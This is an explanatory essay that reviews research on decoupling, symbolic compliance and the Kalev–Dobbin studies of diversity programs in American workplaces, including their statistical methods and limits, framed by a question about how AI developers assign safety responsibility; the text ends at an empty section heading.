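# Assigned responsibility compared with rules and training: evidence from organizations and what it implies for AI safety officers

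## Why organizations adopt policies that change little, and three remedies

Assigned responsibility means making a specific person, office or committee answerable for whether an organization meets a goal, such as fewer accidents or fairer promotions. Organizations can also write rules or train their staff, and many do some of each. Sociologists and management researchers have studied which of these changes what people do. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades and found the broadest gains in managerial diversity where employers had made someone responsible for it. People now cite this result in arguments about how companies that build AI should run their safety policies.

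A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is such a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. People have to carry out the framework by arranging the tests, reading the results and deciding what the company does about them. Anthropic, for example, has designated a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to implement its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the evidence on whether such appointments matter comes from organizations that have nothing to do with AI.

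### A goal without an owner

A hypothetical company runs a dozen warehouses, and its chief executive announces that it will halve back injuries within three years. The company tells every employee, puts up posters, and describes the goal in its annual report, but nobody's job changes. Warehouse managers still receive a daily count of parcels shipped and earn a bonus based on it. The safest way to lift a heavy parcel takes two people, which is slower than having one person do it. Managers mention the goal at the start of shifts for a few weeks, but when the holiday season arrives, the second lifter goes back to packing. Two years later, a board member asks about progress. The chief executive asks the head of operations, who asks the warehouse managers. They all remember supporting the goal, but no one has added up the injuries recorded in each site's log.

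No one in this story opposed the goal or decided to drop it. Kalev and colleagues treat the pattern as a basic finding of organizational research: workers ignore newly announced goals and keep pursuing the old ones with the old routines. Some stick to what they know because they have more information than they can handle. Old ways of working also take on a meaning and value of their own over time, and managers may see no benefit to themselves in the new goal. In their example, a university department now advertises its jobs openly, but "department chairs still ask their pals for leads."

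### Decoupling and ceremonial compliance

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does day to day. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) attributed this gap to outside expectations. Laws, professions and public opinion define which departments, job titles and procedures a proper organization should have. An organization without them looks negligent, so it adopts them whether or not they improve the work. The prevailing theory had been that organizations have these parts because they coordinate work efficiently.

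Ceremonial compliance is the adoption of a policy or post for the legitimacy it brings, with little effect on the work. "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives safety and econometric analysis as examples. Once environmental safety had become an established public concern, organizations needed safety rules, departments and programs to avoid charges of negligence, and a No Smoking sign served that purpose whether or not anyone enforced it. Similarly, a company's econometric forecasts can reassure investors even if no one reads, understands or believes them, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

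Meyer and Rowan explain why organizations often fail to close the gap between their official rules and their actual work. The rules are general while the work is particular, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Close inspection would therefore mostly produce a public record of inefficiency and inconsistency, so the organization inspects less. It hands work to professionals and leaves them alone. It also states its goals vaguely and avoids data on results. Hospitals, in the paper's words, "treat, not cure, patients." Work continues because people assume that everybody else is acting competently and in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also tend to accept credentials and categories at face value, because doing so is more stable than checking.

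Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations work this way to different degrees. Where customers can easily judge the output, efficiency often decides who succeeds, and formal structure has to match the work closely. Schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units use uncertain methods to produce things that are hard to appraise, so their formal structure is more likely to be ceremonial. The invented warehouse company can at least count injuries. An organization that aims to prevent something that has never happened has no such measure, so by this reasoning its policies are more likely to be ceremonial.

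The paper is theoretical. It offers six propositions and suggests studies to test them, but reports no tests. It does not treat decoupling as fraud. People who act in good faith while their organization's formal policies are largely ceremonial may be making the best of demands that cannot all be met.

### When the appointment is the ceremony

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of organizations and law, applied this way of thinking to civil rights in a 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. The Civil Rights Act made it illegal to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to decide for themselves what counted as compliance. Episode *110* of the podcast Talking About Organizations, which discusses her work, lists ambiguous terms, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement as the features of a law that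 put employers in this position. Employers responded by creating new offices and posts to deal with the law. When such a response survived a legal challenge, or never met one, other employers were likely to copy it, and it could become the normal way to comply. The abstract of one of Edelman's grants, reproduced on Grantome, describes such internal structures as "symbols of attention to law."

Appointing someone may not fix ceremonial compliance, because on Edelman's account the appointment may itself be ceremonial. An equal opportunity officer with a title and a place on the organization chart shows regulators that the employer is paying attention, whether or not hiring changes. Edelman and two co-authors found something similar in a 1999 study of internal grievance procedures. Employers used these procedures to protect themselves from liability, even when the procedures did little to reduce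 discrimination. Courts could come to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, though some still held the employer liable.

Even a conscientious officer does not fully escape the problem. *From the Editor*, a journal editor's introduction, describes research by Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande on personnel officers who handle discrimination complaints inside companies. The officers saw fair resolution as the aim, but they resolved conflicts in ways that fitted their role in the organization.

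Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard* contrasts two views of why employers adopt diversity programs that change little. Edelman and her co-authors regard much diversity practice as window dressing, while Kalev and Dobbin think employers sincerely want diversity but do not know which programs produce it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly had also considered window dressing as an explanation in 2006, but a decade later Dobbin and Kalev argued that employers could not have picked ineffective programs on purpose, because they did not know which ones were ineffective. The difference matters because research on what works will help sincere employers do better, but employers who want a symbol will adopt the least demanding version of whatever it recommends. If it recommends a responsible officer, they will appoint one without power.

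### Three remedies and four terms

The warehouse company has three ways to revive its goal. It can write a rule, such as requiring two people to lift any parcel over 25 kilograms. It can send all its managers on a half-day course about lifting. Or it can assign responsibility for the number of injuries to a named person, office or committee. People learn what to do from a rule, and how and perhaps why from training, but neither determines who will notice when nobody does it. A person with the job of reducing injuries will probably write rules and arrange courses, so the interesting comparison is often between rules and training that someone is responsible for and the same rules and training without such a person.

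Kalev and colleagues use slightly different categories, which do not include written rules. They compare what they call structures of responsibility (affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff) with training and feedback for managers, and with mentoring and networking programs for employees.

Suppose the company chooses the third remedy and appoints Ruiz as head of injury prevention. She now has *responsibility* for reducing injuries, and if they do not fall, she has failed at her job. *Authority* is the power to make or block a decision, and Ruiz has none. She cannot order a second lifter onto a shift or stop a packing line, and her budget needs approval from the head of operations, whose own targets are for the number of parcels. *Accountability* is the expectation of having to explain one's decisions to someone who can reward or penalize them. Ruiz has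 it if the chief executive reviews the injury figures with her every quarter. If nobody ever asks about them, her responsibility exists only on paper. She may also lack *expertise*, which is separate from the other three, since she could be a trained ergonomist or have come from the accounts department.

Responsibility without authority has some value. Ruiz can add up the logs, which nobody did before, and she can report and persuade. But when a warehouse manager refuses, she can only complain to someone above them both, and if injuries rise, she is a convenient person to blame for other people's decisions. A decision owner is the person whose approval a particular decision needs and who answers for it afterwards. Ruiz would be one if no new packing line could open without her approval and she had to answer for the injuries on it.

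The federal rules on affirmative action are meant to keep employers from creating a post without power. They require government contractors to assign the program to a staff member who "must have the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" to carry it out (quoted in Kalev and colleagues). But an employer can copy that wording into a job description without giving the person any of these things.

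### How an assignment could change the work

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument for assigning a goal to a specialist. As Kalev and colleagues summarize him, executives who want to achieve specialized goals must appoint specialists and give them authority. Any further goal given to a line manager competes with production quotas and financial targets, a conflict that an office with a single purpose doesn't have. Weber's specialist has both responsibility and authority, so Ruiz's job, as the company has set it up, doesn't follow his advice.

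Much of such a specialist's work is monitoring. The affirmative action officers whom Kalev and colleagues describe review local figures every year, track where the employer has fewer women and minority workers than the labor market would suggest, and keep managers informed about their own departments. If Meyer and Rowan are right that decoupling depends on a lack of inspection, continuous monitoring addresses the cause directly. By the same logic, an organization that is comfortable with the gap between its policy and its practice has a motive to withhold data from its monitor.

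A full-time advocate also has time to raise the goal in meetings where it would otherwise be overlooked and to build programs to advance it. A newly appointed diversity manager at a technology company told Kalev and colleagues in 2001 that the company had realized it needed "someone in there to really pay attention." Kalev and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson in which equal opportunity departments did not directly increase diversity but expanded recruitment programs, which did. Some of an office's effect may therefore be credited to the programs it expanded.

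Assignment may also counter diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group can assume that someone else will do a shared task. Kalev and colleagues expect decoupling wherever diversity is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility." Naming one person removes that person's excuse but could give everyone else a new one, because a warehouse manager who used to think of injuries as partly his problem may now think of them as that person's. A committee with members from several departments might avoid this, but its members might wait for each other to act.

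The remaining mechanism is the expectation of review, which psychologists have studied in many experiments. Kalev and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people showed less bias in assigning jobs when they knew that the experimenters would review their decisions. But accountability does not always reduce bias. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, surveyed the literature to establish when it weakens biases, has no effect or strengthens them. Hall (2015) cites their survey for the finding that accountability can both weaken and amplify biases, and cites other studies that link it to squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations.

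The outcome depends on what people know about their audience and whether they have already committed themselves to a position. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment that tested a model of this. According to the model, people who know the audience's view and have not yet taken a position save effort by moving toward that view. If they don't know the audience's view, they can't do this, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning before someone else does, which is termed preemptive self-criticism. In the same model, people who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said.

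Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-wrote the 1999 review, told Government Executive in 2017 that accountability makes people more self-critical only if they expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Accountability seldom meets these conditions, according to Tetlock: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." A chapter on intelligence analysts by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which the National Academies published, lists other factors that could alter the effect, including whether reviewers look at how an analyst reached a conclusion or only at whether it proved accurate, and whether they tolerate dissent.

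Ruiz will learn to bring good news to her quarterly review if the chief executive plainly wants it, and she will defend her program if the review comes only after she has spent three years on a design of her own. Under Tetlock's conditions, someone competent whose opinion she cannot guess should therefore review her plans before she has settled on them.

Companies may find it hard to provide an audience whose views employees don't know, because employees usually have a fair idea of what their superiors would like to hear. *Do the Right Thing* put account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and the effects of accountability differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory work. Accountability could lead participants to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate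 information. An audience with unknown views may therefore have to come from outside the chain of command.

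## The 2006 study of 708 American workplaces

To compare the programs, Kalev and colleagues needed to know who each workplace's managers were each year and when the employer started and stopped each diversity program. Federal records covered the managers, but no one had recorded the programs, so the researchers asked about them by telephone.

### The data

American private employers with more than 100 employees must file an annual report, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles complaints of job discrimination. Government contractors must file if they have more than 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000. The report gives the race, ethnicity and gender of employees in nine broad job categories. One category covers all management jobs above first-line supervisor, so the head of a small department counts the same as the chief executive.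 The study can show whether women and black employees got into management, but not how senior they became.

Kalev and colleagues randomly sampled workplaces from these reports in nine industries, including food, insurance and health services, and took no more than one workplace from any parent company. They then interviewed the person who knew most about each workplace's personnel history, typically a human resources manager with 11 years on the job. They completed 833 interviews, a response rate of 67 percent. They dropped 125 workplaces with too little data, most of them because the interviewee could not say when at least one program began. The remaining 708 workplaces supplied 16,265 establishment-years of data between 1971 and 2002, where an establishment-year is one workplace in one year.

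The interviewers asked about seven programs: the three responsibility structures (affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff), diversity training, diversity evaluations, networking programs and mentoring programs. An affirmative action plan sets goals and a timetable, and assigns a staff member to carry them out. On a diversity committee, people from different departments oversee diversity efforts, suggest remedies and monitor progress. Diversity evaluations rate managers partly on their diversity record.

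By 2002, 63 percent of the workplaces had an affirmative action plan and 39 percent had diversity training. Committees, evaluations and networking programs each existed in 19 percent, and diversity staff and mentoring programs each existed in 11 percent.

Management became more diverse over these three decades regardless of what employers did. In the average workplace, white men's share of management jobs fell from 81 to 61 percent. White women's share rose from 16 to 26 percent, black women's from 0.4 to 2 percent, and black men's from 1 to 3.1 percent. The researchers had to separate the effect of the programs from this general trend.

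### How the estimates work

A simple comparison of workplaces with and without a committee would be misleading, because employers who create committees may always have been more willing to promote women. Kalev and colleagues therefore used a fixed-effects model, a statistical model that compares each organization with itself over time, removing its stable traits. They also included a term for each calendar year, to remove changes that affected all workplaces at once, such as new laws. In simplified form, the model is:

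log(p / (1 − p)) = workplace term + year term + b₁ × plan + b₂ × committee + … + b₇ × mentoring + controls + error

p is the share of a workplace's managers who belong to a particular group, such as black women. Each program variable is 1 in the years when the workplace has the program and 0 otherwise, and the researchers measured p one year later. If the model is right, b₂ is therefore the average difference a committee makes over the years it exists. The controls include the workplace's size, union status, and recruitment efforts, and the makeup of its other employees and of the local labor force.

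The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who don't, so if 20 percent of managers are women, the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The researchers chose this scale because black managers were so rare that even tripling their share added only a couple of percentage points. Zero has no logarithm, so for a workplace with no managers from a group, they entered half a manager. They reported that other substitutions gave similar results.

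The researchers estimated the equation for white men, white women, black women and black men together, because a job that goes to someone in one group cannot go to someone in another.

### What followed each program

The coefficients for the seven programs were as follows. One asterisk marks an estimate that would arise less than 5 percent of the time if the program had no effect, and two asterisks mark one that would arise less than 1 percent of the time.

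| Program | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | −0.078** | 0.086** | 0.005 | 0.039* |
| Diversity committee | −0.081** | 0.175** | 0.242** | 0.114** |
| Full-time diversity staff | −0.055 | 0.104** | 0.123** | 0.128** |
| Diversity training | −0.038 | −0.001 | −0.066** | 0.031 |
| Diversity evaluations | 0.028 | 0.061* | −0.027 | −0.081** |
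| Networking programs | −0.083** | 0.080** | 0.012 | −0.096** |
| Mentoring programs | −0.011 | −0.004 | 0.213** | 0.037 |

Only committees and full-time staff preceded gains for white women, black women and black men alike. Affirmative action plans preceded gains for white women and black men. Their overall effect on black women was zero, but the effect was negative in manufacturing and positive in services. After training, the odds for black women fell by 7 percent, and there was no other detectable change. After evaluations, the odds rose by 6 percent for white women and fell by 8 percent for black men.

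The largest number in the table, 0.242, is for black women in workplaces with a committee. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.242 gives 1.27, which means a 27 percent rise in the odds. Black women held 1.4 percent of management jobs in the average workplace when it created its committee, which is odds of 0.0142. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 0.0181, or a share of about 1.8 percent. Kalev and colleagues say black women's share rose 30 percent, but a share cannot rise by a larger percentage than its odds, so 27 percent is closer to what the coefficient implies.

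These percentages correspond to few people. The average workplace in the data had 702 employees, 12.4 percent of them managers, or about 87 managers (this count and those below are calculated from the study's averages). An increase from 1.4 to 1.8 percent raises the number of black women among those managers from about 1.2 to 1.5, so about one workplace in three gained a black woman manager it would not otherwise have had. The number of white women rose from about 20 to 23, and the number of black men rose by about 0.2. Kalev and colleagues call even the best programs' effects modest, and write that these programs alone "will not soon change the look of management."

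The estimated gains and losses also do not quite match. After an employer created a committee, white women, black women and black men together gained 3.8 percentage points, but white men lost only 1.9 (again, arithmetic from the study's averages). Taken literally, this would mean that Hispanic, Asian and other managers lost the remaining 1.9 points. The researchers did not estimate an equation for those groups, and their method does not force gains and losses to balance, so the effect sizes are best read as approximate.

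### Programs in combination

An employer with a diversity manager often also runs training, so Kalev and colleagues tested whether the other four programs worked better where someone was responsible for diversity. They combined the three responsibility structures (plans, committees and staff) into a single variable, which was 1 if a workplace had any of them. They then estimated the effect of each of the four programs without a responsibility structure, and how much that effect changed with one.

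Each program did better for one of the disadvantaged groups:

| Program | Group | Without a responsibility structure | Change with one | Sum (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | White women | −0.064 | +0.132** | 0.068 |
| Diversity evaluations | White women | −0.042 | +0.136* | 0.094 |
| Networking programs | Black men | −0.172* | +0.118* | −0.054 |
| Mentoring programs | Black women | −0.042 | +0.344** | 0.302 |

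Mentoring made no detectable difference to black women's odds in workplaces without a responsibility structure, but where one existed, their odds were about 35 percent higher after mentoring. Networking programs still harmed black men's odds where a responsibility structure existed, but less than where none did. White men's odds after evaluations and mentoring were also lower with a responsibility structure than without one.

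This part of the study comes closest to comparing training that someone is responsible for with training that nobody is. However, the merged variable mostly measures affirmative action plans. Workplaces had a plan in 42 percent of establishment-years, a committee in about 5 percent, and full-time staff in about 5 percent. Its own coefficients for white women, black women and black men (0.081, 0.007 and 0.042) are also nearly the same as those for plans alone. The evidence that responsibility improves training therefore comes mainly from workplaces with a plan, rather than from those with a committee or a diversity manager.

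Kalev and colleagues found a similar pattern among federal contractors, who usually have to assign someone to handle compliance. Among other employers, the odds for white women fell by 9 percent after diversity training, and those for black women by 11 percent. Among contractors, the odds for white women rose by 11 percent after training and those for black men by 9 percent, while black women saw almost no change. But full-time diversity staff did less for black managers at contractors than elsewhere. The government may also audit contractors, and any benefit could come from that instead.

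White women's odds rose with each additional program, but black women's rose only in workplaces with three or more, and black men's did not rise significantly with any number.

### Compliance reviews and lawsuits

Employers made no gains after signing a government contract, which subjects them to the affirmative action rules, and the odds for black women fell by 4 percent. But the government also checks whether some contractors follow the rules, and 32 percent of the contractors in the study had been through such a compliance review. After a review, the odds rose by 8 percent for both white women and black men.

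An employer's first discrimination lawsuit also raised the odds by 15 percent for white women, 4 percent for black women and 3 percent for black men. After a discrimination charge was filed with the EEOC, the odds rose only for black men, by 3 percent.

Kalev and colleagues estimated these effects with all seven programs in the model, so inspection and lawsuits appear to matter independently of the employer's own programs. White women gained more after a lawsuit than after an employer appointed full-time diversity staff. Employers are not sued at random, though. Those with unusually few women in management may be more likely to face a lawsuit, and they also have the most room to improve. Still, the contrast between signing a contract and undergoing a review fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that formal commitments can remain ceremonial when nobody inspects the work.

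### The popular reading

*Diversity Training Doesn't Work* (Snibbe, 2007), a short article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, brought a simplified version of the finding to a wider audience. Snibbe quoted Kalev as calling diversity training "a sham" and reported that companies that tackled individual bias "actually thinned their pools of women and black managers." That overstates the results. Training preceded a decline for black women but no detectable change for white women or black men, and evaluations preceded a gain for white women. Snibbe also quoted Shirley Davis of the Society for Human Resource Management, who replied that training can work if it engages the audience, has the leadership's endorsement and tells employees what to do differently. Davis did not know whether companies that bought her organization's training later attracted and kept more women and minority employees.

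For women, committees had larger effects than full-time staff, which counts against the common reading of the study that an employer should put one person in charge. The gap is clear for black women (about three standard errors, on a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent) and less certain for white women (about one and a half). For black men, the two were about equal. If committee members waited for one another to act, it was not enough to cancel the benefit. Kalev and colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people from different parts of the organization to take responsibility for the goal. A diversity manager in a separate office may find that harder to do.

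Affirmative action plans also involve more than assigning responsibility. The employer has to count its workforce every year, compare the count with the labor market, and write down goals. Any of these could produce the gains without a responsible officer. Kalev and colleagues cite the economist Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors with plans, in which employers' hiring goals had positive effects even though hardly any employer met them. Every plan in the 2006 data combined measurement, goals and assigned responsibility, at least on paper, so the estimates cannot show which mattered.

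How the researchers grouped the programs also affects the conclusion. They put diversity evaluations with training, as a remedy for bias, but a manager whose appraisal depends partly on her diversity record is accountable for it. Because evaluations had mixed results, the study supports giving the goal to a dedicated person or group more than it supports making every manager partly accountable for it.

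The study also did not compare written rules about diversity with assigned responsibility. Its only measure of rules was a control variable that counted general personnel policies, such as hiring guidelines, job descriptions, promotion ladders and pay grades. Each additional policy was associated with odds about 1.5 percent lower for black women and black men, and with no detectable difference for white women. Employers might write such policies for many reasons unrelated to diversity, so this is weak evidence about the effect of writing a rule to reach a goal.

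Employers who made special efforts to recruit women and minorities also saw the odds rise, by 11 percent for white women, 14 percent for black women and 10 percent for black men. These gains are about as large and as broad as those for full-time diversity staff, and recruitment is an activity rather than an assignment of responsibility. Because the model holds recruitment constant, the estimate for diversity staff excludes any gains they achieved by expanding recruitment, and probably understates their total effect.

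Kalev and colleagues did not compare mandatory training with voluntary training in this paper, though people sometimes cite it in arguments against mandatory training. The training was mandatory in 70 percent of the workplaces that trained managers. The team examined the difference in later work.

The researchers recorded whether a post or committee existed and when it began, but not how much power it had. In their conclusion, they describe responsibility structures as combining "accountability, authority, and expertise," but this is an assumption about the typical case. Some of the diversity managers may have been able to block a promotion, while others could only send memos. If the weak posts achieved nothing, the average effect understates the effect of a strong one.

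### Could something else explain the results?

Employers chose whether to adopt these programs. The fixed effects account for an employer's constant support for diversity, but not for a change in that support. Suppose a new chief executive arrives in 1994, creates a diversity committee that year, and personally pushes for more women in management. The number of women managers rises after the committee appears, even if the committee does nothing. The researchers controlled for the share of women and minorities in the top ten positions, but they asked about it only at ten-year intervals and filled in the years between, so the model could easily miss the year leadership changed.

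The researchers added markers for the two or three years before each program began, to pick up earlier events, such as an impending lawsuit or bad publicity, that might have caused both the program and the promotions. Most of these markers showed no significant effect, and the estimates for the programs barely changed. The researchers also reran the analysis for each program using only workplaces that adopted it at some point. The results were similar, so the effects are unlikely to merely reflect differences between employers who adopt such programs and employers who never do. Neither check rules out the possibility that a chief executive adopted a program and made other changes in the same year, and that those other changes led to the promotions.

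Interviewees may also have misremembered when programs began, since some might have started decades earlier. Random errors in the dates would tend to make programs look weaker than they are, because some years with a program would count as years without one. The researchers encouraged interviewees to consult records and colleagues, and they repeated the analysis with data from 1990 onward, where memories should be better. The main results held. However, this second analysis left out the fixed effects for workplaces, which were the study's main protection against differences between employers, because including them would have made it impossible to estimate the effect of any program adopted before 1990.

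An employer can also change the figures without changing anyone's job. Some critics have argued that in the 1970s, employers reclassified women and minority employees as managers to improve their federal reports. A diversity officer whose success depends on those reports might have a motive to encourage this. Kalev and colleagues cite Leonard's reply that relabeling alone would have reduced the number of black employees in lower job categories, a reduction the federal data generally do not show. They also found few workplaces with sudden jumps in women or black managers, and removing those workplaces did not alter the results.

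The main table has 28 program coefficients, of which one or two would pass the 5 percent test by chance if no program had any effect. Seventeen passed, and most of them also passed the 1 percent test. The results for programs combined with responsibility structures are less secure. The four results above are among 12 that the researchers estimated for the three disadvantaged groups. After a strict correction for 12 tests, only training for white women and mentoring for black women would remain significant (arithmetic from the published standard errors). Ten of the 12 estimates were positive, though, which gives some support to the general pattern.

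Observations of the same workplace in successive years are not independent, and ignoring this makes estimates look more precise than they are. Kalev and colleagues corrected for the possibility that each year's error depended partly on the previous year's. The results were similar, except that the effects of affirmative action plans on white men and white women were significant only at the 10 percent level. Researchers today more often cluster the standard errors by workplace, which adjusts for all the correlation within a workplace.

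### Programs that start at different times

A newer criticism concerns the fixed-effects method itself. Economists call a model like this one, with terms for both workplaces and years, two-way fixed effects. It was a standard way to study programs that organizations adopt at different times. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the model's estimate is a weighted average of many simple comparisons. Each one takes the change over a period in workplaces that adopt a program and subtracts the change in workplaces whose status stays the same. Those comparison workplaces may never have had the program or may not have it yet, but they may also have adopted it years earlier.

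Comparing new adopters with earlier ones understates a program's effect if that effect grows over time. Suppose a committee adds one percentage point to women's share of management each year it exists. Workplace A creates its committee at the start of 1985 and workplace B at the start of 1995. Over the next five years, both gain five points from their committees. Subtracting A's gain from B's leaves zero, so B's committee appears to have had no effect. Comparing B with a workplace that had no committee would give the correct five points.

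The 2006 study's estimates are probably too low if the influence of committees and diversity staff grew with experience, and probably too high if it wore off, because newer committees would look better next to older ones whose effects were fading. Goodman-Bacon (2019) notes in *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing*, a plain-language guide to his results, that the method gives extra weight to organizations that adopt in the middle of the period, even where effects are constant.

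According to the same guide, the problem shrinks when many organizations never adopt the program, because comparisons with earlier adopters then carry less weight. The problem should therefore be smaller for committees and diversity staff, which over 80 percent of the workplaces did not have in 2002, than for affirmative action plans, which most workplaces had, many from early on.

The model also estimates the effects of seven programs at once. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, showed that in such models the estimate for one program can include part of the effects of the others. The estimate for committees, for example, could include some of the effect of training. This would not happen if each of the other programs had the same effect everywhere and at all times, but Kalev and colleagues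 found that training had different effects at contractors and other employers, and that plans had different effects in manufacturing and services.

How much this matters varies. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalyzed a study of daycare regulations and found that their corrected estimate of one coefficient was significantly different from the original and much closer to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, found hardly any contamination when they reanalyzed Project STAR, an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee schools. They found that the contamination becomes sizeable when the effect of a treatment is related to the chance of receiving it. That could easily happen with diversity programs, because employers may adopt the ones they expect to work for them.

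Some of the 2006 checks bear on these criticisms, although the researchers designed them for other purposes. The researchers found no evidence that programs worked differently in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, or that they worked better for early adopters. This makes some kinds of variation less likely, but it does not show whether a program's effect grew as the program aged. The analysis restricted to adopters is more informative, because leaving out the workplaces that never had a committee removes many of the sound comparisons and gives more weight to the faulty ones. The results did not shift noticeably, as they should have if faulty comparisons had been badly distorting the estimates.

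A reanalysis could settle more of this. Goodman-Bacon recommends an event study, which estimates the outcome separately for each year before and after adoption. For committees, this would show whether women's share of management was already rising beforehand, and whether any gain grew or faded afterwards. Comparing new adopters only with workplaces that had no committee yet, or never created one, would avoid the problem of A and B. It would not separate the committee's effect from that of a new chief executive who creates the committee and promotes women in the same year. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) treat that kind of problem separately from the problem of timing in their review of the new methods, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*

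Better comparisons usually make the estimates less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the older method has low variance but may be biased, and proposes tests for when the bias is likely. The trade-off would be severe here because only about 135 of the 708 workplaces had a committee in 2002 and about 78 had full-time diversity staff (calculated from the published percentages). To remove contamination as well, researchers would have to match each workplace that created a committee and changed nothing else with another that had the same other programs. There may be few such pairs.

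A reanalysis might change the results for affirmative action plans most. Their estimated effects were small and lost some of their significance when the researchers corrected for correlation between years. Many workplaces had also had plans for a long time, and *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that early adopters are the most likely to receive negative weights, so a benefit in those workplaces lowers the overall estimate. The table may therefore understate the benefit of plans. Because plans also account for most of the merged responsibility variable, the findings about combining training and mentoring with responsibility could change too.

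## Rules and training without an owner

*Rage against the Iron Cage* (Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev, 2015) came closer to comparing assigned responsibility with written rules than the 2006 study, which did not make that comparison. It estimated how the makeup of management changed after employers adopted particular rules against discrimination, and whether the change differed where a diversity manager or a federal agency was watching.

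They used the same telephone survey, so this is a second analysis of largely the same workplaces rather than a replication. They kept 816 of the 833 workplaces and estimated missing start dates statistically, for a total of 18,452 establishment-years from 1971 to 2002. They again used a fixed-effects model and added Hispanic and Asian managers, for eight groups in all.

### Rules that managers can evade

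Employers adopted three of the rules to limit managers' discretion. Under a job test, managers must choose from the top scorers. Written performance evaluations give every employee a score, which makes it harder for a manager to promote a friend. A grievance procedure lets employees take a discrimination complaint to a tribunal that can overturn the manager's decision and discipline the manager.

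Two other rules make jobs more visible. A posting policy requires managers to advertise openings to current employees, and a job ladder sets out in writing which jobs lead to which. Dobbin and colleagues also examined programs that involve managers in finding candidates, such as recruiting trips to women's or historically black colleges.

The main coefficients are below, with asterisks as in the table for the 2006 study.

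| Practice | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | Asian-American men | Asian-American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tests for managers | −0.020 | −0.050* | −0.110** | −0.097** | −0.071* | −0.093** | −0.046 | −0.098** |
| Performance evaluations | 0.014 | −0.059** | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.034 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.025 |
| Grievance procedure | −0.005 | −0.036* | −0.078** | −0.050** | −0.044 | −0.048* | −0.121** | −0.042* |
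| Job postings | −0.015 | 0.056** | 0.002 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.069** | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| Job ladders | −0.114** | 0.034 | 0.099** | 0.015 | 0.024 | −0.002 | 0.074* | 0.081** |
| Recruitment of women | −0.063* | 0.129** | 0.078** | 0.085** | 0.063 | 0.096** | 0.171** | 0.083** |
| Recruitment of minorities | −0.038 | 0.034 | 0.076** | 0.087** | −0.016 | 0.019 | −0.025 | 0.036 |
| Diversity manager | 0.006 | 0.062* | 0.142** | 0.161** | −0.034 | 0.193** | 0.066 | 0.177** |

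Job tests and grievance procedures each preceded declines in the share of managers from six of the seven disadvantaged groups, while evaluations preceded a decline only for white women. The declines involve few people. A coefficient of −0.110 lowers the odds by about 10 percent, which would take black men from their average of 2.4 percent of managers to about 2.2 percent. No disadvantaged group had a detectable decline after employers introduced job postings or job ladders, and some gained. Recruitment programs for women preceded gains for every disadvantaged group except Hispanic men. Dobbin and colleagues credit diversity managers with gains for all seven groups, but their estimates for Hispanic men and Asian men are not statistically significant.

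Dobbin and colleagues attribute the declines to managers' resistance. People who feel controlled tend to reassert their independence, and a manager who resents a test can find ways around it. In the 1950s, white managers at the meatpacking company Swift told black workers they had failed tests that nobody had scored, then promoted white workers without testing them. *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2016) describes a more recent case, in which a new human resources director at a West Coast food company found that white managers were testing only strangers, most of them from minorities, and hiring white friends without a test.

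Such cases show that evasion happens, but not that it caused the declines, and Dobbin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe managers' motives. Lower scores among some groups could also explain the results on job tests, but Dobbin and Kalev reply that the decline also affected white and Asian-American women, who typically score well. The declines may also have begun before the rules did. The researchers checked this with a marker for the three years before each adoption. The marker was significant for several combinations of practice and group, although they report that the overall pattern held.

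The division between rules that control managers and rules that make jobs visible is also partly a matter of judgment. A job-posting policy tells a manager what to do just as a job test does, yet white and Hispanic women gained after employers introduced one, so the results don't show that rules in general backfire. A rule's effect may depend on whether anyone else can see a manager break it. Employees can notice that someone got a job that was never posted, but they are unlikely to know which candidates took a test or how they scored.

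### What monitoring changed

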